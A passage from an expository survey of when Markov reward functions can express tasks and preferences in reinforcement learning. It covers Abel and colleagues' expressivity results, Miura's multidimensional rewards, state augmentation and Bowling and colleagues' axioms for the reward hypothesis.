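The start values of 12 and 21 together contain the same four terms as those of 11 and 22, paired differently, so J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22). If 12 and 21 were each better than both 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward expresses the task, under either criterion. The same argument rules out the corresponding order on two-step trajectories.

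The occupancy polytope of this environment is a rectangle. Its horizontal axis is the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 in s₀, from 0 to 5.26, and its vertical axis is the same for s₁, from 0 to 4.74. The four policies are the corners, with 12 and 21 diagonally opposite each other. Any reward makes value vary linearly across the rectangle, so if there are no ties, the worst corner is opposite the best. The best corner can be any of the four, and the middle two can come in either order, so a reward can produce only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of these policies.

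The rectangle also shows how the two criteria differ. Suppose only 22 is unacceptable. If 11, 12 and 21 have equal start values, the sum means that 22 must have the same value, so no reward can meet the equal criterion. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives 11, 12, 21 and 22 start values of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, which meets the range criterion.

Abel and colleagues state that no reward can express the task of using each action in exactly one state, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. This follows from policy improvement. Suppose that 12 and 21 both had higher start values than 11 and 22 in some two-state environment. Policy 12 would have to reach both states, because changing an action in an unreached state doesn't change the start value. Changing one action turns 12 into 11 or 22, which have lower start values, so no single change improves 12, and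 it is optimal from every state. By the same argument, so is 21. Both actions are then optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption.

### What the state leaves out

A blog post with the same title, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), gives a more natural example. A robot has to go all the way round an obstacle in the middle of a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both moves optimal in every cell of the loop, because both policies pass through every cell. On a loop of eight cells, at least 2⁸ = 256 policies would then be optimal, including one that steps back and forth between two cells for ever. The right move depends on how the robot reached its current cell, which can't be determined from its position alone.

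Abel and colleagues and Skalse and Abate both use another example, "always move in the same direction" on an open grid. How serious this failure is depends on where the agent can start. If it can start in any cell, each of the four acceptable policies reaches every cell, so all four moves would have to be optimal everywhere, which would make every policy optimal. If the agent always starts in the same cell, the four straight paths share only that cell. A designer can then give 0 for any first move and for continuing outwards along a path, and −1 for everything else. With this reward, the only deterministic policies that are optimal from that cell are those that move in a straight line. The original set of four policies is still inexpressible, but only because other policies follow the same paths and differ in cells they never reach.

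Abel and colleagues treat policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches as a separate case. For an agent that starts in A, "always stay" and "stay in A, move from B" are two such policies. No reward can separate such policies, but this is harmless because they never behave differently. One of Pitis's axioms excludes preferences between them.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, there are pairs of environment and task for which no Markov reward works. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate this more strongly, claiming that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. An environment with one state is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Each deterministic policy there repeats one action forever, so a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set.

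The stronger version is true of every environment with at least two states and two actions. If some policy misses a state, the set containing only that policy is inexpressible. If every policy reaches every state, the argument about 12 and 21 applies to any two policies that differ in exactly two states, so no reward can place both above all the others.

### Finding a reward or ruling one out

Start values are linear in the reward, so a linear programme can search for a reward that expresses a given task. For an acceptable set, Abel and colleagues first list what they call the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. They calculate the occupancy measures of the acceptable and fringe policies and then solve for the rewards and a margin ε:

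maximise ε, subject to J(g) = J(g′) for all acceptable g and g′, and J(g) ≥ J(f) + ε for every acceptable g and fringe policy f.

The rewards need fixed limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise ε could grow without bound. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards that achieve it express the task. If it is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Suppose the only acceptable policy in the stay-or-move example is "move from A, stay in B". The fringe then consists of "always stay" and "always move". With rewards between −1 and 1, the programme assigns a reward of 1 to staying in B and −1 to everything else. The acceptable policy is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the other policies are worth −10, a margin of 18. If the task is instead to use each action in exactly one state, the fringe consists of the policies 11 and 22. The constraints imply J(11) + J(22) + 2ε ≤ J(12) + J(21), and since the two sums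 are equal, ε cannot be positive.

Making every fringe policy worse than every acceptable one is enough because of policy improvement. From any policy, a sequence of single-state changes leads to an optimal policy without ever lowering the start value. If the sequence starts at an acceptable policy, it can't leave the set, because its first step outside would be to a fringe policy, which has a lower start value. Some optimal policy is therefore acceptable. Such a sequence from any unacceptable policy to that optimal policy must pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy and is therefore worse than every acceptable one.

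With n states and k actions, each policy differs in exactly one state from n(k − 1) others, so the fringe is at most n(k − 1) times as large as the acceptable set. The paper gives a bound of k times, which is too small, but the running time is polynomial either way. For an order on policies or trajectories, the programme has one constraint for each comparison. The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description can be very long. With 30 states and two actions, a complete ranking contains more than a billion deterministic policies.

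The programme also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward expresses a given partial order on policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Abel and colleagues prove this by translating a logic problem into an environment. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause, where each clause states a value for each of three variables and requires at least one of them to have its stated value.

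In the environment, the agent makes a single choice, which leads by chance to one of several final states with unknown rewards. Each variable has two final states, one for true and one for false, and an action that leads to each with probability ½. The task requires this action to be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so one of the two states must give 1 and the other 0. Each clause has an action that leads with equal probability to the final states for its three literals. This action must be better than a guaranteed 0, so at least one of the three states must give 1, which satisfies the clause. For clauses of negated variables, the published proof instead requires the action to be worse than a guaranteed 1. This condition is wrong, but the proof can be corrected by requiring every clause's action to be better than a guaranteed 0.

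### The same task in several environments

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can put the constraints from all the candidates into one linear programme. Abel and colleagues show that this programme may have no solution even when each environment's constraints can be satisfied separately. In their example, the agent starts by moving at random to s₁ or s₂, and the acceptable policies take action 1 in s₁ and action 2 in s₂. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other, so the acceptable policies lead to s₁. In the second environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the same policies lead to s₂. A reward that depends only on the state must favour s₁ in the first environment and s₂ in the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both.

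If the reward can depend on the action, the designer can assign 0 to acceptable actions and −1 to all others. This reward works in both environments because it doesn't involve the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in, but that is too strong for this task.

The problem can remain for partial orders, though, as Abel and colleagues suspected. Suppose the agent's first action takes it to a left or a right room, where it stays forever, choosing repeatedly between actions 1 and 2. In one environment, action 1 leads left and action 2 leads right. In the other, the directions are swapped. Among policies that always take action 1 in the rooms, the task ranks starting with action 1 above starting with action 2. Among policies that always take action 2 there, it ranks starting with action 2 higher.

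In the first environment, a reward of 1 for taking action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right room expresses the task, and in the second, rewarding the opposite actions expresses it. But no single reward R(s, a) works in both environments. Adding up the first requirement over the two environments cancels the rewards in the rooms and implies that starting with action 1 has a higher reward than starting with action 2, while adding up the second requirement implies the opposite.

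### How often rewards fail in small environments

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible sets are by running their linear programme on randomly generated tasks. Most environments had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point, they sampled 200 acceptable sets and measured the fraction that a reward could express under each criterion. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the acceptable set, and how much its policies differed from one another.

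The fraction was below one in nearly all cases and was often higher under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. It fell as the sets grew and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Some of this follows from counting. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, and each policy differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state. By the argument about 12 and 21, a pair that differs in two or more states is inexpressible, so at most one random pair in ten can be expressible. But a designer's acceptable policies are not a random sample, and they may well have more in common than random policies do.

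In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed with the linear programme. They used the Russell and Norvig grid world, with a 0.35 probability that a move slips sideways. They chose two acceptable policies that are extremely cautious near the fire. In squares next to it, the agent moves at right angles to its intended direction and relies on slips to make progress. They then trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

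Agents trained with the designed reward quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. When the reward was the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policies came close on average but didn't match completely. The comparison favours the designed reward because the programme built it from the same policies that the experimenters used to score the agents. Abel and colleagues note that the two rewards convey different objectives and that neither is necessarily better.

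### Separating acceptable policies from the rest

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an exact geometric condition for when a reward can separate a finite set of acceptable policies from a finite set of unacceptable ones. Some reward gives every acceptable policy a value of at least a threshold c, and every unacceptable policy a value less than c, if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets' occupancy measures don't overlap. This is because two such hulls are disjoint exactly when a flat boundary can separate them, and a reward with a threshold defines such a boundary.

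This is the range criterion. In the rectangle, the hulls of {12, 21} and {11, 22} are the two diagonals, which cross in the middle, so no straight line can separate them. The hull of {11, 12, 21} is a triangle that leaves out the corner 22, so a straight line can separate the triangle from that corner. Miura connects failures like the one with the diagonals to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which such preferences violate.

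The equal criterion is stricter. The optimal occupancy measures always form a face of the polytope, so the acceptable policies must be exactly the deterministic policies whose occupancy measures lie on one face. The rectangle's faces are its four corners, its four edges and the rectangle itself, which give the 9 possible optimal sets counted earlier.

A list of rewards can single out more sets of policies than one reward can. Miura gives each reward in the list a minimum and counts a policy as feasible if its start value under every reward meets that reward's minimum. Such a list can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. When this condition holds, a hyperplane separates each unacceptable policy's occupancy measure from that hull, so one reward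 per unacceptable policy is enough, and often fewer will do. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, so a list of rewards can single out any acceptable set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

Two rewards are enough for the task of using each action in exactly one state. In Miura's solution, action 2 gives +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and action 1 gives 0 under both. A policy is feasible if its value is at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second, which means that its expected discounted number of uses of action 2 is between 2 and 8. This number is 4.74 for policy 12, 5.26 for 21, 0 for 11 and 10 for 22, so only 12 and 21 are feasible.

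However, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step uses action 2 five times on this measure, so it is also feasible, even though it often repeats an action. The two rewards separate the four deterministic policies correctly but don't exclude every random policy that behaves differently. This is unavoidable here by Miura's condition, because the coin-tosser's occupancy measure is at the centre of the rectangle, halfway between those of 12 and 21. No list of rewards can exclude the coin-tosser while keeping both 12 and 21.

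### Adding memory to the state

A designer can exclude the coin-tosser by changing what counts as a state. Suppose the state in the alternating environment also includes the agent's last action. There are now five states: the start, and s₀ or s₁ after either action. Let the reward be 1 whenever the agent changes its action and 0 otherwise. An agent that changes its action every time has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and any repetition lowers this. The first action doesn't affect the return, so policies 12 and 21 are both optimal. Policies 11 and 22 are worth 0, and the coin-tosser, which changes its action half the time, is worth 4.5.

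This is state augmentation, and it works because the reward is Markov on the larger set of states. The result about allowed actions still applies there. Both actions are allowed at the start, but afterwards only the one that the agent didn't take last. Similarly, if the robot on the loop remembers the direction of its last move, the reward can penalise it for turning back. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, designers can use the linear programme to detect when the states contain too little information for a task.

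The method is much older than these results. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. If the state records only the robot's present situation, this reward isn't Markov. They label each state with a summary of the relevant history, in this case whether a request is outstanding. The labels must leave the original transition probabilities unchanged, and the state and label together must determine the reward at every step. Every policy on the labelled states then corresponds to a history-dependent policy in the original environment with the same value, so an optimal policy for the larger MDP gives an optimal policy for the original task.

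Storing the whole history is rarely practical. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts the space needed for a history of length H at up to the order of (n + k)ᴴ for n states and k actions, which is about 62 billion for ten states, two actions and H = 10. A summary can be far smaller. One extra bit is enough to reward an agent for having reached a goal at any time in the past, however long the history. But Bacchus and colleagues also show that some tasks need a lot of memory. If the reward depends on whether a condition held exactly m steps ago, the agent has to remember whether it held at each of the last m steps. That takes 2ᵐ labels, or about a million for m = 20.

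The larger set of states also makes learning slower. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant events and determines the reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that combining its states with those of the environment produces an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms keep their convergence guarantees. But *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) notes that an algorithm that treats the combined states as unrelated has large regret, because there are usually many of them. An efficient algorithm has to use the fact that the environment is the same in every state of the machine.

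Someone also has to decide what the agent should remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) notes that designers usually add the memory in advance, with complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. An agent without that knowledge can't tell why the same action in the same state is only sometimes rewarded, and it behaves suboptimally. The paper's algorithms look for an automaton that explains the rewards received so far and add its state to the agent's own, so that the agent can learn what to remember.

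Even if the state is augmented with the entire history, no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because a policy that randomises is never the only optimal one.

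## What must preferences be like for a reward to express them?

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. Abel and colleagues credit it to Sutton and to Michael Littman, who wrote about it in 2017.

The reward hypothesis is true if a goal is one deterministic policy, because some reward makes that policy the best, but it is false if a goal can be any set of acceptable policies. For example, no Markov reward expresses "use each action in exactly one state". *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that scalar Markov rewards also can't express some tasks that are natural to describe, such as pursuing several objectives or avoiding risk.

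Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference between possible outcomes. They prove that a Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. They don't declare the reward hypothesis true or false, because that depends on whether goals have to satisfy these axioms.

### Preferences over histories

An outcome here is a history, a finite sequence of steps, each an observation followed by an action. Which history occurs usually depends partly on chance, so the preferences compare probability distributions over histories, called lotteries. The preferences don't refer to any environment, and they cover histories that a given environment could never produce, such as staying in A and then finding oneself in B.

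A further assumption links these preferences to policies. If every run is cut off after n steps, each policy produces a lottery over n-step histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good for every n from some point on. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by reward in the same way, using the expected discounted total over the first n steps. The discount may vary with the observation and action, as in White's formalism.

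This way of comparing policies covers discounted, episodic and average reward. It also breaks some ties. If two routes from A to B lead to the same average reward but one gives an extra reward of 5 on the way, its total is eventually 5 higher, so it is better. Ties between discounted values can also be broken. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the first step and a reward of 0.1 at every step both have a start value of 1. But after n steps the second has produced only 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the first is strictly better.

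Some pairs of policies remain unranked because neither policy's running total of rewards stays ahead of the other's. For example, without discounting, rewards of 2, −2, 2, −2, … give running totals of 2, 0, 2, 0, …, while a reward of 1 followed by zeros gives 1, 1, 1, 1, ….

### The axioms of expected utility

The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. X, Y and Z stand for any lotteries.

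| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X, or both |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | X is at least as good as Y exactly when this still holds after mixing both with Z in the same proportion |
| Continuity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y |

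A preference satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on histories. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the ranking the same, and these are the only changes to u that always do.

The axioms have to concern lotteries because a ranking of histories doesn't show how much better one is than another. In the two-state example, suppose someone prefers staying in B for two steps to staying in A for two steps, and prefers that to moving twice. We can't infer from this ranking whether they would prefer staying in A to a coin toss between the other two histories. If they are indifferent between staying in A and the coin toss, the utility of staying in A is halfway between the utilities of the other two. This is consistent with the original rewards, which at γ = 0.9 give the three histories values of 3.8,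 1.9 and 0.

### The fifth axiom and its theorem

Expected utility assigns one number to each history, but nothing so far makes that number a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single step and t·X for the lottery X with t placed in front of every history. The idea is that putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. To express this without utilities, they require indifference between two mixtures:

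- t·X with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise Y;
- t·Y with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise X.

When γ(t) = 1, both are fair coin tosses between X and Y, with one of the two outcomes delayed by an extra step t. The agent is indifferent to which outcome is delayed.

To see how a reward follows, take the expected utility of both mixtures and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·X) + γ(t)u(Y) = u(t·Y) + γ(t)u(X).

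Collecting the terms for each lottery gives

u(t·X) − γ(t)u(X) = u(t·Y) − γ(t)u(Y).

The left side doesn't involve Y and the right side doesn't involve X. The difference is therefore the same for every lottery and can depend only on t. Call it r(t). For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, then r(t) is the utility of the one-step history t. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards, which for three steps is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

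Suppose t is moving from A, X is staying in B twice, and Y is moving from B and then staying in A. X is worth 3.8 and Y is worth 0.9, a difference of 2.9. With t in front of each, they are worth 3.42 and 0.81, a difference of 2.61, which is 0.9 times the original difference.

Conversely, any Markov reward with discounts between 0 and 1 defines a utility for each history, and ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the first four axioms. The last equation holds because both sides equal r(t), and reversing the algebra gives the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

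The preference determines r up to a positive scale factor and, unless it is indifferent between everything, also determines γ. Potential shaping can change this preference even though, as shown earlier, it preserves the ordering of policies. This is because shaping cancels only in the limit of an endless run, and the preference here also covers short histories. In the original two-state example, staying in A once is worth 1 and moving from A once is worth 0. After shaping with Φ(B) = 5, moving is worth 4.5, so it ranks above staying.

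Because r and γ are unique, one can recover them by asking questions. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only the utility of each step t done once and done twice, which it finds by searching for break-even probabilities. The reward is u(t) and the discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For staying in B, the discount is 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9. The discount formula fails for moving, because moving is worth 0 whether done once or twice, but one can follow it with a different step. Moving from A and then staying in B is worth 1.8, and staying in B alone is worth 2, so the discount is again 1.8/2 = 0.9.

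The "only if" half of the theorem applies to preferences over all lotteries. In a single environment, a reward may rank every policy correctly even if the designer's preferences violate an axiom among histories that can't occur in that environment.

### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached almost the same formula a year earlier from an axiom that is easier to judge, called memorylessness. The preferences they consider cover only trajectories possible in a given environment. Under memorylessness, what has already happened makes no difference to which future is better. Formally, for any trajectory τ ending in a state s and any lotteries X and Y starting from s, X is at least as good as Y exactly when τ·X is at least as good as τ·Y.

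Their proof uses the fact that utility is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. For a fixed step t, u(X) and u(t·X) rank the lotteries X that can follow t in the same order, so u(t·X) = r(t) + m(t)u(X), where m(t) is positive.

The multiplier m(t) can be greater than 1. Bowling and colleagues rule this out, so under their axiom no step can increase the weight of the rewards after it. They do allow a discount of 0, which is useful for ending an episode. They state that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom when the multiplier can be any number from 0 up, but 0 has to be excluded. After a step with multiplier 0, all futures are equally good, and memorylessness would then require them to have been equally good without that step.

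Memorylessness still permits some odd preferences. Suppose an agent takes one of two roads to a junction and then goes on to one of two towns:

| Choice | Reward | Multiplier on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Road 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Town 1 | 5 | – |
| Town 2 | 10 | – |

Road 2 is better than road 1 as a trip to the junction, and town 2 is better than town 1 from there. But road 2 followed by town 2 is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while road 1 followed by town 1 is worth 5.

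A stronger axiom, additivity, excludes this. It lets us replace the beginning of a trajectory on both sides of a comparison even when the trajectory is only one part of each lottery and the other parts differ. A fair coin toss between a trajectory τ and nothing is as good as itself. By additivity, the two sides remain equally good if we put a step t in front of τ on one side and in front of the nothing on the other, so a coin toss between t·τ and nothing is as good as one between t and τ. Hence r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), and m(t) must be 1 unless everything that can follow t is worth 0. Utility is then a plain sum of rewards. A fixed chance that the run ends at each step can reintroduce a constant discount.

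Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, under additivity, preferences among trajectories from one starting state determine all preferences among trajectories reachable from it. The utility of a later stretch is the utility of the whole trajectory minus the utility of the part before it. This doesn't work with multipliers, because one could halve the multiplier on every step into some state other than the start from outside that state, and double the utilities of all trajectories from it, without changing any comparison from the start. So the multipliers partly express comparisons between trajectories that begin in different states, which an agent with a fixed start never faces.

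### Are the axioms reasonable?

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that some goods may not be comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values like happiness and justice have a common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs would choose one if its pay rose slightly, but someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law may still be unable to after such a rise.

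When a designer leaves a pair unranked, the agent still has to choose, by chance or by its algorithm, but that choice doesn't give the designer a preference. A reward can be useful even when preferences are incomplete. It can agree with every comparison the designer makes and rank the other pairs arbitrarily, as it does for the partial orders in Abel and colleagues' linear programme. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness in 1962. But a single reward can't also record which pairs the designer left unranked.

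The best-known objection to independence is a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect the preference. The rest is identical in the two choices, so no utility function is consistent with both preferences.

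Independence allows some risk aversion, so Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's conclusion that it excludes risk-sensitive objectives is too broad. Someone who prefers a certain $4 to a coin toss for $10 or nothing satisfies the axiom if the second $5 is worth much less to them than the first.

Bowling and colleagues defend independence by pointing to sequential consistency, a weaker principle that follows from it. Under this principle, what is best after some history shouldn't depend on other histories that could have happened but didn't. The Allais choices break this principle if the 89 per cent event is settled first. If the event doesn't occur, the person chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. To act on both of the original preferences, they have to base this choice on what they would have won if the event had occurred.

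Sometimes people do care about what might have happened. A parent with one treat and two children may not mind which child gets it, but still prefer tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. This preference violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good outcomes to be as good as either one. The usual answer is to include the toss in the history, so that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just getting it. I think that answer works in this case, but the more detail the histories contain, the fewer preferences the axiom rules out.

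Continuity requires a break-even point even when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. Someone might refuse any chance of a fatal accident, however small, in exchange for a slightly faster journey. A common reply is that people accept such chances every day by driving to the shops for small conveniences. This behaviour doesn't oblige a designer to accept the same trade. A designer who refuses it needs something other than a single reward, such as several rewards ranked by priority.

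Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have found in experiments that people's choices systematically violate the expected-utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This answer is less helpful when a designer has to infer the goal from people's choices, because the inconsistent choices are then the only evidence.

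The fifth axiom rules out preferences about how one step fits with another. For example, a guest violates it by wanting fish today after eating meat yesterday, but meat today after eating fish yesterday. Under the axiom, yesterday's meal can weaken or remove the preference between today's meals but can't reverse it, because the multiplier is never negative. Hyperbolic discounting also violates the axiom, because putting empty steps in front of two rewards can reverse the preference between them.

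### Diagnosing the two counterexamples

The theorem helps explain why the tasks from the previous section have no reward. In one kind of task, the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Starting from A, "always stay" and "stay in A, move from B" produce identical histories. The assumption that links policies to histories therefore makes them equally good, so preferring one violates that assumption, whether or not the axioms hold. A designer who cares what the agent would do in B presumably thinks it might end up there. The model of the environment should then include some probability of reaching B, and the two policies will produce different histories.

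The task of using each action in exactly one state breaks the fifth axiom. Let X be taking action 2 in s₁ and Y be taking action 1 there. After action 1 in s₀, X is better, so u(X) must be greater than u(Y). After action 2 in s₀, Y is better, so u(Y) must be greater than u(X), which contradicts the first requirement. Bowling and colleagues mention only the case after action 1, which is consistent with the axiom on its own.

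Their framework also allows state augmentation. In one version of their theorem, the preferences concern what the designer observes. The designer can observe more than the agent does, so each step can include the agent's previous action.

### Is the hypothesis trivial?

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. Take any preference that satisfies the first four, with utility function u, and reward the step t after history h with

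r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The rewards along a history add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate utilities cancel. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) state in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that, for runs of a fixed length, a history-dependent reward expresses a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four axioms.

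In this form, the reward hypothesis is expected utility theory in different notation. It adds nothing about rewards, and each reward can be as hard to compute as the utility. With two observations and two actions there are four possible steps, so a Markov reward and its discounts take eight numbers, while a separate reward for every history of up to ten steps takes about 1.4 million. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

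The hypothesis rules out more if the reward must be Markov, but how much more depends on what each step records. If each observation includes a complete record of the past, a Markov reward can express any preferences that a history-dependent one can. So whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom depends partly on how the world is described. The guest's preferences about fish and meat break the axiom if a step records only today's meal, but needn't if the step also records yesterday's.

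Several claims could therefore be called the reward hypothesis. One is that every goal has a Markov reward on whatever states are available, which is false. Another is that every goal has a Markov reward on some set of states. This is true of any goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, but it has almost no content beyond that. A more interesting claim is that, for the goals people actually have, a state that briefly summarizes the past is enough to define a Markov reward. No theorem here decides this, because it depends on which goals people have, and the answer can differ between tasks.

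The disagreement with *The Reward Hypothesis is False* is largely about whether a rational goal must satisfy the axioms. Both sides accept that some easily described tasks have no scalar Markov reward. Those who think a rational goal must satisfy the axioms consider such a task badly specified, while those who think the task is a good goal consider it a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take the middle position that anyone who writes down a Markov reward should know that it imposes all five axioms and should consider whether the goal fits them.

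*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that evolution is goal-directed in a different sense. A bacterium moves towards food and regulates its acidity within its lifetime, but these activities serve a goal that operates across generations.

### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho compare rewards to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different grammar but the same meaning. They treat a reward function as notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and potential shaping changes the numbers but not the preference they express.

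A preference over policies doesn't determine a reward until someone decides how rewards combine over time. Suppose staying in A gives 1 per step, moving gives 0, and the designer wants the agent to move to B and stay there. Staying in B must give more than 1.11 per step if the discount γ is 0.9, and more than 2.5 if it is 0.4. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preference determines both the reward and the discount because it also ranks lotteries over short histories. A ranking of policies contains much less information about those lotteries.

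Two notations for the same goal can differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho's example is that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" may lead to the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards are convenient because the Bellman equation applies to them directly. They are also easier to combine than behaviour is. If a rat has one best route to a large cheese and a blue one, and another to the large cheese and a pink one, averaging the routes may take it straight to the large cheese, missing the other two. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three, although simply adding the two reward functions would count the large cheese twice.

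### Optimal policies without a reward

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of outputs. Colaço Carr and colleagues observe that existing guarantees for such methods assume that some underlying reward generates the comparisons, an assumption that is hard to verify and often unrealistic. They ask when a preference has an optimal policy, even if no reward expresses it. In their setting, every run has a fixed length and transitions may depend on the whole history. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as any other policy's.

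It isn't enough for preferences to be complete and transitive. In one counterexample, the agent's first observation after acting is random. The agent prefers to use action 1 in lotteries where one particular observation is certain, and prefers to avoid it in all others. At the start the observation is uncertain, so the best plan is never to use action 1. If that particular observation then arrives, it has become certain, and using action 1 is better. No policy is therefore best both before and after the observation. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of reversal.

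Half of the independence axiom is enough to prevent this. It requires that if X is at least as good as Y, mixing both with the same Z in the same proportion leaves X at least as good. Full independence also requires the reverse, so that mixing can't turn a strict preference into a tie. With the weaker condition, we can construct a deterministic optimal policy by working backwards from the end of the run, choosing at each history an action that leads to the best lottery given the choices already made for later histories. Any other policy's lottery from that history is a mixture of lotteries that are no better, so by the condition the mixture is no better either. The Bellman optimality equation is the special case in which a reward expresses the preference.

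No reward can express some preferences that satisfy the weaker condition, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Suppose a designer ranks journeys with no chance of a crash by their expected return, and ranks all other journeys below them, by the chance of a crash alone. The designer prefers a safe return of 5 to a safe return of 3. But if each is mixed with the same chance of a crash, the two mixtures are equally bad. Full independence fails because mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference. Mixing never reverses a preference, though, so an optimal policy exists.

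A reward can't reproduce the ranking of lotteries here, but it can still reproduce the set of optimal policies in any one environment. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, under their condition, a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions at every history that can occur. A history-dependent reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others therefore has the same optimal policies. But the designer must solve the problem before writing down this reward, and the reward may be wrong once the environment changes.

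The same description of optimal policies shows how much an agent needs to remember. Suppose it keeps only the time and a summary of its history, such as the last few observations. It can act optimally if and only if, at each time, all the possible histories with the same summary share at least one optimal action. This holds whether or not a reward expresses the goal.

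## Can one reward stand for several goals or a hard constraint?

Designers often have several goals. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Designers can often easily write a separate Markov reward for each goal, R₁ to Rₖ. If the environment and discount factor are the same for all of them, each policy has k start values, J₁ to Jₖ. One policy may be safer and another may be faster, so the designer also needs a rule that ranks policies by their k start values, such as "prefer the fastest policy that is safe enough".

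### Why only weighted sums work

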